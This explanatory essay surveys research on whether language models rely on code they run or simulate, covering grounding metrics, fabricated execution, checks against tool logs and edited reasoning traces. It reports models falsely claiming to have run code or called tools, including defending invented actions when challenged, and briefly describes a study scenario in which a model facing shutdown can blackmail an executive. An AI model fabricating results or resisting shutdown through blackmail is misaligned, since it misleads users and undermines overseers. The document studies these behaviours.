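Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, tried to reduce reasoning outside the code. Their model, THINC-4B, writes one plan in prose, then only blocks of code, each followed by its output, until it gives the answer. To test whether the model reasons in code, they measured the share of traces in which the final answer appears in the output of at least one block. The share was 99.2% for THINC-4B, compared with 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent, which both alternate between prose and code.

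The measure is useful for finding answers that the model worked out elsewhere, since a model cannot copy a number that no program printed. (A search for the exact text could miss a match when the program prints 0.5 and the model answers ½.) Finding the answer in the output is much weaker evidence that the answer came from there, because the model may have solved the problem in prose and run code only to confirm the result. Hwang and colleagues list this as a common fault of models that alternate between prose and code, and a trace with this fault would pass their count. They also describe models that make an arithmetic mistake in prose and copy the wrong value into the next program as a constant. Python cannot detect the mistake, and the wrong answer it prints would also pass.

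An answer can appear in a program's output by coincidence. One of THINC-4B's problems asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for some distinct positive integers a and b. The model's second program prints the count, 70, and then lists all 70 integers, from 5 to 99. The list includes 71, so if the model had wrongly answered 71, that number would also have been in the output.

THINC's format makes these problems less likely but doesn't rule them out. A larger model wrote the training examples, and its instructions allowed it to think freely before the first block of code. Hwang and colleagues kept examples in which this opening took up as much as half the text. Each block also ran in a fresh Python process, so the larger model had to copy earlier results into later programs as constants and could make mistakes in doing so.

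Failed runs give some indirect evidence that models depend on the code they run. When rStar2-Agent's first block of code failed, it still reached the right answer in 39.1% of cases, but when its first five blocks all failed, it never did. THINC-4B's accuracy was between 64% and 69% after one to three failures, but 33.3% after five. If the models were getting their answers without code, failures should do less harm. However, harder problems probably cause more failures and would lower accuracy anyway.

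To show that the answer depends on the interpreter's output, someone would have to change that output, for instance from 70 to 71, and see whether the answer changed to match. This test could mislead in THINC-4B's example, where several programs confirm the same count. A model given 71 in one output and 70 in all the others might reasonably answer 70, even if it relied on the outputs.

### Where the program came from

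Suppose that an interpreter runs a model's program and the user receives exactly what it prints. The program could still be this:

```python
print(80)
```

If a model writes the program `print(80)`, changing it to `print(92)` would change the answer to 92, so the answer depends on the program. But the program doesn't show how the model arrived at 80.

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, studied programs that five models wrote for mathematical problems. They counted a program as grounded in mathematics if it called a suitable library function, implemented such a function from scratch, or solved a simple problem with basic operations. The ungrounded programs searched through all possible values, were disorganised, or had "No Logic", meaning that they returned a result without calculating it. One "No Logic" program sets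 `x = 6`, with the comment "lcm of 3 and 2" (least common multiple), and returns x.

On school-level problems, 16% of the programs by StarCoder2, an open model, had no logic. These programs were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 48% for its programs that called library functions. On harder problems from the MATH500 dataset, the figures were 46.1% and 10%. The labels are approximate because they were assigned by an automatic classifier, which agreed with human annotators on 81% of a test sample. Al-Khalili and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that models memorise answers. They may be right, but an answer such as 6 looks the same in a program whether the model remembered it, guessed it or calculated it in its activations. The accuracy may also be high because models write bare answers mostly for questions that are easy for them.

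Perhaps more often, a model does part of the work before it writes the code. In another example from the study, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one of which is twice the other. The program sets `x = 4` and `y = 8` and calls Python's function for the divisor. The model has already solved for the two numbers, so Python computes only the divisor. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined 20 programs by StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 that the classifier had labelled as using basic operations. In 8 of them, the model had worked out a step itself and got it wrong, and the error carried through the rest of the program.

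Whether a program is grounded in mathematics doesn't determine how much of the answer it computes. Al-Khalili and colleagues class brute-force search as ungrounded, but in the line that checks every integer up to 200, Python does all the counting. The expression `66 + 40 - 2 * 13` reflects more mathematical insight, but Python only combines three counts that the model has to supply.

Even when Python computes the answer, something other than the problem may have influenced which program the model wrote. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions, with and without a remark from the user that suggested an answer. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 83% when the model reasoned in prose, and from 95.8% to 90.7% when it wrote and ran Python. Running code made the model more accurate, but the suggestion reduced its accuracy by about five points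 either way.

Usually, when GPT-4o chose the suggested answer, its code was correct or nearly correct, but it misread the output. One question was to find the probability that four students chosen at random from a class of 28 would include at least two of the three best geography students. The code printed about 0.0452, which is 37/819. GPT-4o converted this to 51/3448, the suggested option, which is about 0.0148.

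In one case the program itself gave the suggested answer. Three red and three blue lamps stand in random order, and three of the six, chosen at random, are on. GPT-4o had to find the probability that the leftmost lamp is red and the leftmost lamp that is on is also red. Its program treated these events as independent and returned 0.5, which matched the suggested ½. The correct answer is 7/20. A reader can find the mistake in the program but can't tell whether the suggestion led to it or GPT-4o would have made it anyway. To find out, one would have to ask the question many times with and without the suggestion and compare the programs.

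## Code that is never run: simulated and invented results

If no interpreter runs the line of Python, the model itself produces the 80 that follows it. The model may simulate the line by going through the integers and keeping a count. It may predict the output from what similar code usually prints. Or it may calculate the answer another way, such as 66 + 40 − 2 × 13, without using the line.

Two changes would distinguish between these. Replacing `!=` with `==` makes the line count the integers up to 200 that pass both checks or neither, which gives 120. Changing 200 to 230 in the question but not in the line makes the correct answer 92, while the line would still print the same number as before.

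| How the model gets its answer | Answer after `!=` becomes `==` in the code | Answer after 200 becomes 230 in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates the line | 120 | 80 |
| Guesses what such a line prints | 80 | 80 |
| Works from the question | 80 | 92 |

The guessing model gives 80 for the edited line because it treats the line as the familiar version. Real models may simulate a few steps and guess the rest, or detect a mismatch between the code and the question. The amount of working is another clue, because only a simulation needs more steps for a longer loop.

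In *fabricated execution*, a model presents an output as the result of running code that no interpreter ran. The output may still be right. For example, a model might get 80 by carefully simulating the line, then falsely write that it ran the code.

### A model in place of the interpreter

In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) deliberately had a model simulate lines of code that Python cannot run. One of their examples asks how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The model writes a program that goes through the objects and calls an undefined function, `is_fruit`. Software tries to run each line in Python. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and writes the new values. For the orange, it writes that `object_is_fruit` is true. Python then takes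 over again and adds 1 to the count.

The program ends with 7, so the model must have classified a pepper as not a fruit. If it had classified it as a fruit, Python would have returned 8. The final number therefore depends on the values the model supplied. The software records which lines Python ran and which the model simulated, but the trace contains only the result of each simulated line, not how the model arrived at it.

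Li and colleagues tested the method with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that language models had found difficult. Python and the model together got 84% right. Python alone got 48%, because many of the tasks call for judgements that are hard to program, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. When the model simulated the whole program, it scored 63% if it wrote out the variables after each step and 57% if it gave only the final answer.

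For comparison, the same model scored 72% with an ordinary chain-of-thought and 55% when it answered immediately. Simulating code without writing down the variables thus barely improved accuracy on average. As in the experiment by Tong and colleagues, we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the model simulated the programs badly or ignored them.

### Guessing what familiar code prints

A model can sometimes predict a program's output correctly without simulating it. For example, every correct sorting algorithm returns the same list for a given input, so a model that recognises a sorting program can just write the numbers in order. In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) gave three models eight sorting routines and lists of 10 to 40 integers. GPT-3.5-Turbo was accurate on the longest lists but wrote considerably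 fewer tokens for them than for shorter ones, although simulating every step would have needed more. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime".

Other results also suggested that the models were not simulating the code. Accuracy was only weakly related to the number of steps an algorithm takes. It was higher for well-known algorithms, such as insertion sort, than for less common ones, where the models did trace the steps but failed even on short lists. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 often made mistakes on long lists with repeated numbers, apparently because they left out some of the repeats. A sorting program reorders numbers without dropping any, so a model that was following the program would be unlikely to make this mistake.

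La Malfa and colleagues tested what happens when the familiar output is wrong by making small changes to five classic programs. The changes altered the output but not the length of the code or the order of magnitude of the number of steps. One program adds the integers from 1 to n, and its variant adds the even ones and subtracts the odd ones. For n = 10, the original returns 55 and the variant returns 5. All three models (the third was Llama-3-70B) were accurate on the originals and much less accurate on the variants. Explicitly telling the models to simulate the code step by step helped only slightly.

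The drop in accuracy is consistent with guessing, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A model that answers 55 has probably mistaken the variant for the original, while one that answers 7 has more likely simulated the variant and made a slip.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed the language instead of the program. Each prompt contained a program in a small version of C and formal rules for what every symbol does. In one variant, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracted, `-` added, `==` meant "not equal" and `!=` meant "equal". (In a Python changed like this, the line about 3 and 5 would count 120 integers instead of 80 without any edit.) In another variant, letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replaced the symbols. Most of the models could read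 the rules, since they scored close to 100% at matching rules to English descriptions.

The table shows how often four of the eleven models correctly predicted the final values of all variables, on 162 programs the researchers adapted by hand from coding problems.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
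| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Both variants require a model to apply new rules for the same number of steps. QwQ could mostly do this when the symbols were unfamiliar, so its sharp drop in accuracy in the middle column comes from what it had learned about the familiar ones. But even QwQ did not always fail this way. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in another formal notation with larger steps, it scored 71% with exchanged meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly had the problem on these programs, but on much larger, randomly generated programs its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with exchanged meanings.

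Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked the models for a full execution trace, with every rule and intermediate state in order. With the usual meanings, o3-mini had predicted the final values correctly for all the programs, but it got the whole trace right for only 5%. The figures were 100% and 17% for GPT-5-mini, and 99% and 32% for Gemini. The test is strict, because a single misnamed rule makes the trace wrong, and a model may simulate a program in larger steps than the formal rules do. Still, a correct output from one of these models gives little reason to expect that the model could also list the formal steps correctly.

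### When the names go

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models predict a program's output from its structure or from its names, which don't affect what Python computes. They renamed everything in 37 programs from one benchmark and 96 solutions to competition problems from another, LiveCodeBench. Some versions used neutral placeholders such as `var1`, others strings of nearly identical characters, and others misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

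Accuracy usually fell. On LiveCodeBench, neutral placeholders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 75.5% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 80.2% to 65.3%, but DeepSeek V3's only from 99.3% to 98.6%. Strings of nearly identical characters lowered accuracy more, to 56.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. But such names are hard to tell apart, so they would also hinder a model that was actually simulating the code.

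On LiveCodeBench, misleading names hurt both GPT-4o (82.3%) and Llama 4 Maverick (75.5%) less than placeholders did, possibly because a wrong but distinctive name still helps a model keep track of a variable. If the models mainly guessed from names, misleading names should have hurt them most.

A second experiment by Le and colleagues gives better evidence of guessing, because they examined which wrong answers the models gave. They wrote new inputs for the programs so that the correct outputs differed from those in the published benchmark, and left out programs with only a few possible outputs. The models sometimes gave the old output, most often GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on LiveCodeBench. An old output is very unlikely to appear by chance, so the models had probably seen it in training. They gave old outputs less often when the programs had ambiguous or misleading names, which suggests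 that the original names helped them recall those outputs.

### Training a model to simulate its own code

Models can get better at simulating code with training. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded, line by line, what happened when Python ran about 30 million functions. A language model rewrote these records as explanations in ordinary English, and the researchers discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output. They trained models on the remaining explanations, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for predicting a program's output correctly and −1 for getting it wrong.

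One of the models was CWM, which its developers had already trained on execution records in a more rigid format. The released version correctly predicted the output of its own programs 57.7% of the time on one set of competition problems and 68.6% on another. The version that Maimon and colleagues trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs reached 80.2% and 86.5%.

The model's prompt for each prediction contained the program and an input, but not the problem statement or the expected output. The model therefore could not ignore the code and answer from the problem statement, unless it recognised the problem from the code. Guessing is harder to rule out, because the reward in the last stage depends only on the final output.

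Maimon and colleagues then let the model use its predictions. It wrote a solution, simulated it on the sample tests that came with the problem, and then either submitted the solution or changed it. It could write up to ten versions. On the first set of problems, 63.2% of its submissions were correct. The same model got 65.3% with real test results, so simulated results were nearly as useful. A version of CWM trained only to solve problems, and given no test results, got 60.8%.

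Without the training, the procedure lowered the share of problems solved. The open model Qwen3-32B solved 44.7% of the same problems normally and about 34% when it had to simulate its own tests. Maimon and colleagues examined examples and found that the untrained models predicted outputs poorly and did not use the feedback. A model may therefore write out a simulation without using it, just as it may not use the output of a real tool.

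### Results presented as real

People who use a chatbot often cannot tell whether it has an interpreter. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied this in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between anonymous users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The website that hosted the conversations gave the models no tools, so whenever a model wrote that it had run something, the claim was false.

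O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 conversations that involved Python, then checked 754 of them by hand. In 84, a user asked the model to run code or to give its literal output. When one user asked for the result of some code, the model wrote, "Here's the result of running the above code", and added a plausible output. Another user had supplied eleven numbers and wanted to know which of them add up to 389. The model wrote a script that tries every combination, followed by a block labelled as output with two solutions:

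30 + 105 + 248 + 6 = 389

248 + 101 + 26 + 14 = 389

Both sums are correct, but neither 6 nor 14 was among the user's numbers. A script that only combines the numbers on the list could not have printed either sum, so here the transcript alone proves that the output did not come from the code. Usually the code could have printed the invented output, and a reader needs other evidence to tell that it didn't.

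Of the 84 conversations, 35.7% included a statement by the model that it could not do something, such as run code. O'Brien and colleagues did not count fabrications, and the remaining 64.3% cannot be used as that count, because in some of those conversations the model gave an output without describing how it was produced. For a short exercise, that output may well have been right.

Asking a model whether it ran code is not a reliable way to find out. During a chess-like game, one user told the model to call a random function for a number from 1 to 8. Its reply was "The random function returned the number 3." Several turns later, the user asked whether it had really called a function, and the new reply described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". Other models may defend the false claim. O'Brien and colleagues quote a report by the research organisation Transluce, which found that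 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 frequently made up actions it had supposedly taken and justified them at length when users challenged it.

### When a model answers before its tool has run

Models can still fabricate results when they have tools. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. As with a code interpreter, the model must request an operation and receive the result before it can answer. A trace counted as fabricated if the model received no tool output but still stated a result or an action that only a tool could have provided. The share of fabricated traces ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%.

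These rates are lower bounds. Gurram also had language models judge the traces that contained no tool call, and the rule had missed about a third of the ones they considered fabricated. By the judges' count, the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 65.5%.

The *harness*, the software that passes text to and from a model and runs its tools, caused most of the fabrication. In Gurram's harness, the model requested a tool with a line beginning "Action:" and finished with a line beginning "Final Answer:". Nothing made the model stop after an action. If it went on to write a final answer in the same piece of text, the harness accepted the answer and ended the task without running the tool. A model asked about the weather in Mumbai could therefore request the temperature and then make one up. Of the 469 proprietary-model traces with no executed tool call, 462 contained an action and a final answer written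 together.

In those cases, the model wrote a request for a tool and then continued with the text that would normally come later, including a result it had not received. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a language model keeps producing tokens until something stops it, but the temperature reported to the user is still unfounded.

The fabrication rate depends on both the model and the harness. In the same harness, GPT-4o called a tool in all of its 50 traces and GPT-4.1-nano in 99% of its 200. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces in this harness, where tool calls are written as lines of text, and in 93.5% when it used a native tool-calling interface.

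Splitting the rate into two factors shows how much it can hide:

share fabricated = share without a tool call × share of those that are fabricated

The judges found almost the same rate of fabricated results for GPT-4o mini (14.5%) and GPT-4.1 mini (14.0%). GPT-4o mini made no tool call in 120 of 200 traces and fabricated a result in 29 of those. GPT-4.1 mini made no tool call in only 30 traces, but fabricated a result in 28. A harness that forced a stop after each action would help reduce the number of traces without a tool call, but it would not change what a model writes when it has no result.

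The simulated tools do not seem to have caused the fabrication. In a smaller test with a different set of tasks, Gurram gave four OpenAI models either simulated tools or real ones, including a Python interpreter. The models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 13.8% of tasks with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Most of the models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

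### Checking a claimed run against the log

The best evidence that code ran is the log kept by the tool or the harness, such as the code execution records that OpenAI and Anthropic return to developers. With a log, someone can check whether a call was carried out, whether its inputs match what the user asked for, and whether the values in the answer appear in the tool's output. If the tool gives the same output for the same input, they can also repeat the call to check the recorded result. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls and got the recorded result every time, apart from the run dates in forecasts.

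Checking only the answer can accept far more results than checking against the log. On the same 306 traces by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a simple comparison with a reference text accepted 63.4% of the answers, while a check against the log accepted 5.6%. The reference texts described the tasks ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the correct values, so an answer could pass by mentioning the right city. Three human annotators who saw the same descriptions judged 85 of the traces that could be checked, and in eight cases the majority also accepted a plausible result although no tool had run.

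A crude check of the logs can also be misleading. Gurram tried flagging any answer that contained a number found in no tool output. For GPT-4o mini, 24% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 56% of its answers overall, so the check did worse than picking answers at random. This was partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. The check also needs at least one tool output for comparison, so it cannot catch a model that never called a tool.

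### Checks without a log

Someone who sees only a chat window can check a model's reported result by running the code on their own computer. One WildChat user did this with a script that counts the parameters of a neural network. The script printed 6,565,536, but the model had given 7,155,072. A mismatch shows that the model's number did not come from that script. A match is less informative, because the model may have simulated the script correctly or worked out the answer in another way.

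A user can test whether an interpreter is running by asking for the output of a program that a model could not plausibly work out or guess. A program that prints random numbers works well if the user fixes the *seed*, the starting value from which the program generates them. The same seed and version of Python produce the same numbers on every computer, so the user can check them, while a model without an interpreter would have to carry out a long and intricate calculation. A single random number from 1 to 8 with no fixed seed would not help, because every value is equally believable. One WildChat user asked for five lists of random numbers with the seed 42069. An unusual seed like this is a good choice, because training text may contain the outputs for popular ones.

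Programs that print the current time are a similar case. A model's prompt may include today's date, but without a tool the model has no access to the current time to the second. The user can compare the reported time with a clock, allowing for time zones and a short delay.

A third type of test uses a calculation that is too long to simulate. Length alone is not enough. If the line about 3 and 5 ran up to 10 million, no model could write out the loop, but the shortcut still works:

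3,333,333 + 2,000,000 − 2 × 666,666 = 4,000,001

Sorting has the same weakness, as the short answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo showed. The calculation should have no known shortcut, and each step should need the result of the one before. SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 64 hexadecimal digits, is suitable. Python can apply it to a phrase, then to the result, and so on a thousand times, in a fraction of a second. Without running the code, a model would have to do millions of small operations without a mistake. Even Maimon and colleagues, who trained models to simulate code, name complex operations such as multiplying large numbers as the main limitation.

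Passing one of these tests shows that the model used an interpreter for the test, but not necessarily for its other answers. A user can combine the test with the count by asking for a program that prints both the count and the SHA-256 hash of the count joined to a word the user chooses. If the model reports 80, the user computes the hash of 80 joined to that word and compares it with the model's. A match means that a real program handled the number 80. The model could still have typed 80 into the program itself, which the user can rule out only by seeing the code that ran.

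## Editing a trace so that the right new answer is known

When a model simulates code in writing, it can list the value of every variable at each line. A researcher can change one of those values and work out what the program would then return, so these lists suit known-target edits. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) made such edits on four sets of tasks and tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families.

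In each task, the model first writes a structure M, and a fixed rule C turns that structure into the answer. If someone replaces M with M*, a model that relies on the written structure should answer C(M*).

| Dataset | Question | What the model writes first | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | What grade does a student's chemistry answer deserve? | A checklist of points, each marked true or false | Count the true points |
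| AVeriTeC | Does the evidence support or refute a claim? | True or false for each of several sub-questions | Derive the verdict from these answers |
| TabFact | Is a statement about a table correct? | A query in a small formal language | Run the query on the table |
| CRUXEval | What does a short Python function return? | The variables' values at each line | Work out the return value from the last ones |

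Developers ask for such structures partly so that people can correct them. A teacher who changes one point on a checklist expects the grade to change too. In one RiceChem example, Qwen3-8B marked seven points as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, and the model gave a 6.

### One changed value

For CRUXEval, Somov and colleagues illustrate the method with this function and the call `f(3)`:

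```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The model's trace gives x = 3 at line 2, and x = 3 and y = 4 at line 3. Its answer is 8. The researchers change y = 4 to y = 7 in the trace and leave the function and the call unchanged. They present the edited trace as the beginning of the model's own reply, add the words "Final Answer:", and let the model continue, so it only has to work out the return line. It will write 14 if it takes y from the trace, or 8 again if it works from the function.

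They use this kind of edit, a corruption, when the model's trace was right. When the trace was wrong, they replace it with the correct one. In their example of a correction, a function converts text to capitals and adds an exclamation mark. For the input `'hi'`, the model's trace skips the capitalization and its answer is `'hi!'`. The corrected trace contains `'HI'`, so the answer should become `'HI!'`.

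After a corruption, the trace leads to 14 while the function still returns 8, so the two give different answers. After a correction, they give the same answer, so a model that writes `'HI!'` may have read the corrected trace or may have worked through the function properly this time. Corrections show whether a person can repair a model's answer by repairing its trace, but corruptions are the better test of where the answer comes from.

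### Agreement before and after the edit

Somov and colleagues compute two main scores over N items. Let Yᵢ be the model's original answer to item i and Yᵢ* its answer after the edit. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

agreement before = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[Yᵢ = C(Mᵢ)]

agreement both times = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[Yᵢ = C(Mᵢ) and Yᵢ* = C(Mᵢ*)]

The first score measures self-consistency. The second also requires the model to follow the edit, so it can't be higher than the first. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of self-consistent cases in which the model followed the edit. The table shows this share for seven of the models on CRUXEval.

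| Model | Agreement before | Agreement both times | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 13% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 24% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 16% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 22% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 43% | 72% |

Without edits, Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces in 74% of cases, more than for any other model. When the traces in those cases were edited, it followed the edit only about a fifth of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B did so almost three quarters of the time.

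Somov and colleagues suggest that models that are good at code compute the answer directly from the function. This fits the Qwen models, which mostly followed edits less often as they got larger and more accurate. But it doesn't explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama families. Llama-3.1-70B followed far more edits than Qwen3-14B, though the two were about equally accurate on CRUXEval (48% and 51%). How the two families were trained probably matters as well as their skill.

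On the other datasets, too, models seem to have relied on the structure most when they could not easily answer correctly without it. On RiceChem, they gave the right grade only 27% of the time on average without a checklist, and the larger models usually followed edits. Qwen3-32B's agreement fell from 85% before the edit to 75% both times. On AVeriTeC, the models judged 82% of claims correctly without a checklist, and Qwen3-32B's agreement fell from 85% to 50%.

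The gap between the two scores was smallest on TabFact, at about 7 points on average, but most models' answers rarely matched their own queries even before the edits, so the second score had little room to fall. AVeriTeC and TabFact also have only two possible answers, so if an edit merely disrupts a model's processing enough to flip its answer, the flip counts as following the edit. CRUXEval is more informative here, because a model is unlikely to write 14 by accident.

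### Stronger instructions, a tool and training

A low score could have several causes, so Somov and colleagues ran three further studies to find out which ones mattered. The first varied the instructions. The normal prompt doesn't mention that the trace might be altered, so the model has no instruction about which source to follow when two conflict. One stronger prompt warned of possible alterations and told the model to give the trace priority. Another called the trace "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said the model would be judged only on compliance.

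Stronger prompts helped some models on AVeriTeC. With the strongest prompt, agreement both times rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1-70B, so part of the earlier disagreement had come from unclear instructions. The prompts made almost no difference on CRUXEval, where Qwen3-8B scored 30% with all three and Qwen3-235B stayed between 14% and 17%.

(Qwen3-235B also fell from 10% to 1% on AVeriTeC, but this is probably not a finding about reliance. Its accuracy dropped to zero on a question with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. The likeliest reason is that it stopped answering in a format the scoring software could read.)

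In the second study, the researchers had a tool perform the last step, applying the rule C, because a model might take y = 7 from the trace and then fail to double it, which would look the same as not using the trace. The model had to copy its trace into a tool call, and the tool's output counted as its answer. The gap between the two scores shrank to less than 3 points for most of the eight models tested this way. On CRUXEval, it shrank most for the Qwen models.

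This shows that the models could read the edited value and reproduce it. It doesn't fully explain why they hadn't used it before, because the tool removes both the last calculation and the opportunity to answer from the function. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from difficulty with the calculation, but that the larger Qwen models on CRUXEval were bypassing the trace. Bypassing fits the CRUXEval scores better. If the last calculation were the obstacle, the smallest models should have had the most trouble following edits, but Qwen3-1.7B followed them more than twice as often as Qwen3-235B.

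As with PAL, the software now guarantees that the answer depends on what the model wrote. Enforcing this lowered accuracy on CRUXEval from 71% to 58% for Qwen3-235B and from 48% to 35% for Llama-3.1-70B. The model may previously have got some of the lost answers right despite a mistake in its trace. Others may just have been lost to badly formed tool calls.

The third study used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred response followed an edited trace, and the other kept the original answer. Agreement both times on CRUXEval rose from 30% to 37% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 34% for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama's result varied a lot between training runs. On RiceChem, Qwen3-8B improved from 52% to 73%.

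In its results on AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and agreement before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but agreement both before and after it went from 31% to 29%. The model had become no more likely to follow an edit, though anyone who measured only accuracy and agreement before the edit would have thought that the training had worked.

### When ignoring an edit is the right response

The edited trace in the example is false, because the function sets y to x + 1 and so y can't be 7 when x is 3. A programmer who found this error in a colleague's notes would correct it and answer 8. If a model does the same, it answers the user's question correctly, but the test counts this as a failure.

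An answer of 8 shows that the model didn't use the 7, but not that it ignored the whole trace. The edited trace still contains x = 3, and the first line of the function gives 4 from that value, so the model may have used the trace to reach 8.

Some researchers do not make this distinction. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and found that the final answer stayed nearly the same in 23 of 30 cases. In one of these cases, the altered reasoning began with the claim that humans do not cause climate change, and the agent still reached its usual conclusion. Khanzadeh calls such traces "Reasoning Theater", but he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. An agent that does this has read the false step and rejected it, so its reasoning plays some part in producing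 its answer.

The models that Somov and colleagues tested could write only the return value, so they could not flag the 7 as wrong. The researchers had switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning to treat all the models alike. A model that checked the 7 and rejected it would therefore have produced the same text as one that never took it into account.

Two of their results count against deliberate error correction as the main explanation. If a model rejects the 7 because it is false, it should accept it when the prompt says that the trace takes priority, but on CRUXEval this instruction barely helped. Models should also follow corrections more often than corruptions, but they generally did the opposite. This second result is weaker evidence because corrections were made only on items where the model's own trace had been wrong, and these were probably harder. A model may have struggled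 with the last step on such items even with a perfect trace.

Asking models directly about tampering doesn't settle the question either. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports that earlier studies that altered a model's reasoning and then asked whether anyone had changed it found modest detection rates. Such yes-or-no questions are also unreliable, because models tend to answer yes. And an edit can leave a model unaffected without being detected, since a model that computes the result from the function may never compare that result with the trace.

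A test that lets the model keep reasoning after the edit can at least separate corrections the model states from those it makes silently. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models with their reasoning switched on. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. When the model changed direction, they counted its reasoning as consistent if it named the flaw and inconsistent if it didn't.

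About half of the cases (49.7%) failed the overall test, mostly because the model was inconsistent after the insertion. The pass rate was 24% for writing code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues think a mistake in code or mathematics forces a model to change course, which it often does without saying so, while a legal question leaves more than one defensible position. So reasoning models, too, often drop a false step without mentioning it.

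These percentages don't measure how often models silently correct errors, because a case passes only if the inserted argument also changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Read literally, this definition fails a model that gives what is arguably the best response, openly refuting the flawed argument and returning to its original answer, because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

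### From the edited run back to the original

In the original run, the trace and the function both lead to 8. The edit makes them disagree and shows which one the model's answer follows. For Qwen3-235B, the answer usually follows the function, but the trace may still have contributed when the two agreed. The model might use y = 4 from the trace as long as it fits the function, and recompute only when it doesn't. The edit would then remove the reliance it was meant to detect.

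One could check for this by making the edited trace more coherent. For example, also changing x from 3 to 6 would make the trace a correct record of the call `f(6)`, with y = 7 and an answer of 14, so it would contradict only the call in the question. If Qwen3-235B wrote 14 much more often in this version, the clash between x and y must have kept it from doing so before. It would also help to know how often the models can predict the outputs without a trace. Somov and colleagues give this figure for most of their models on the other three datasets but not for CRUXEval.

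An edit may also have little effect because it is unlike what the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model acts as a company's assistant, reads that an executive plans to shut it down, and can blackmail him over an affair. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took some from other traces. For others, they let the model continue from the same point many times and picked a sentence with the intended meaning.

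The sentences the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects. In some cases they eliminated the blackmail entirely, while the other insertions mostly changed its rate very little. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a trace matters, because models tend to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit.

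This is awkward for known-target edits of code. A corruption needs a false value, and a capable model would hardly ever write y = 7 after x = 3, however often researchers sample from it. A partial remedy is to select the least unnatural edits. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), edited reasoning steps had to stay within two tokens of the original length and under a limit on perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model under test. For grade-school word problems, the edited version's perplexity could be at most 1.5 times the original's.

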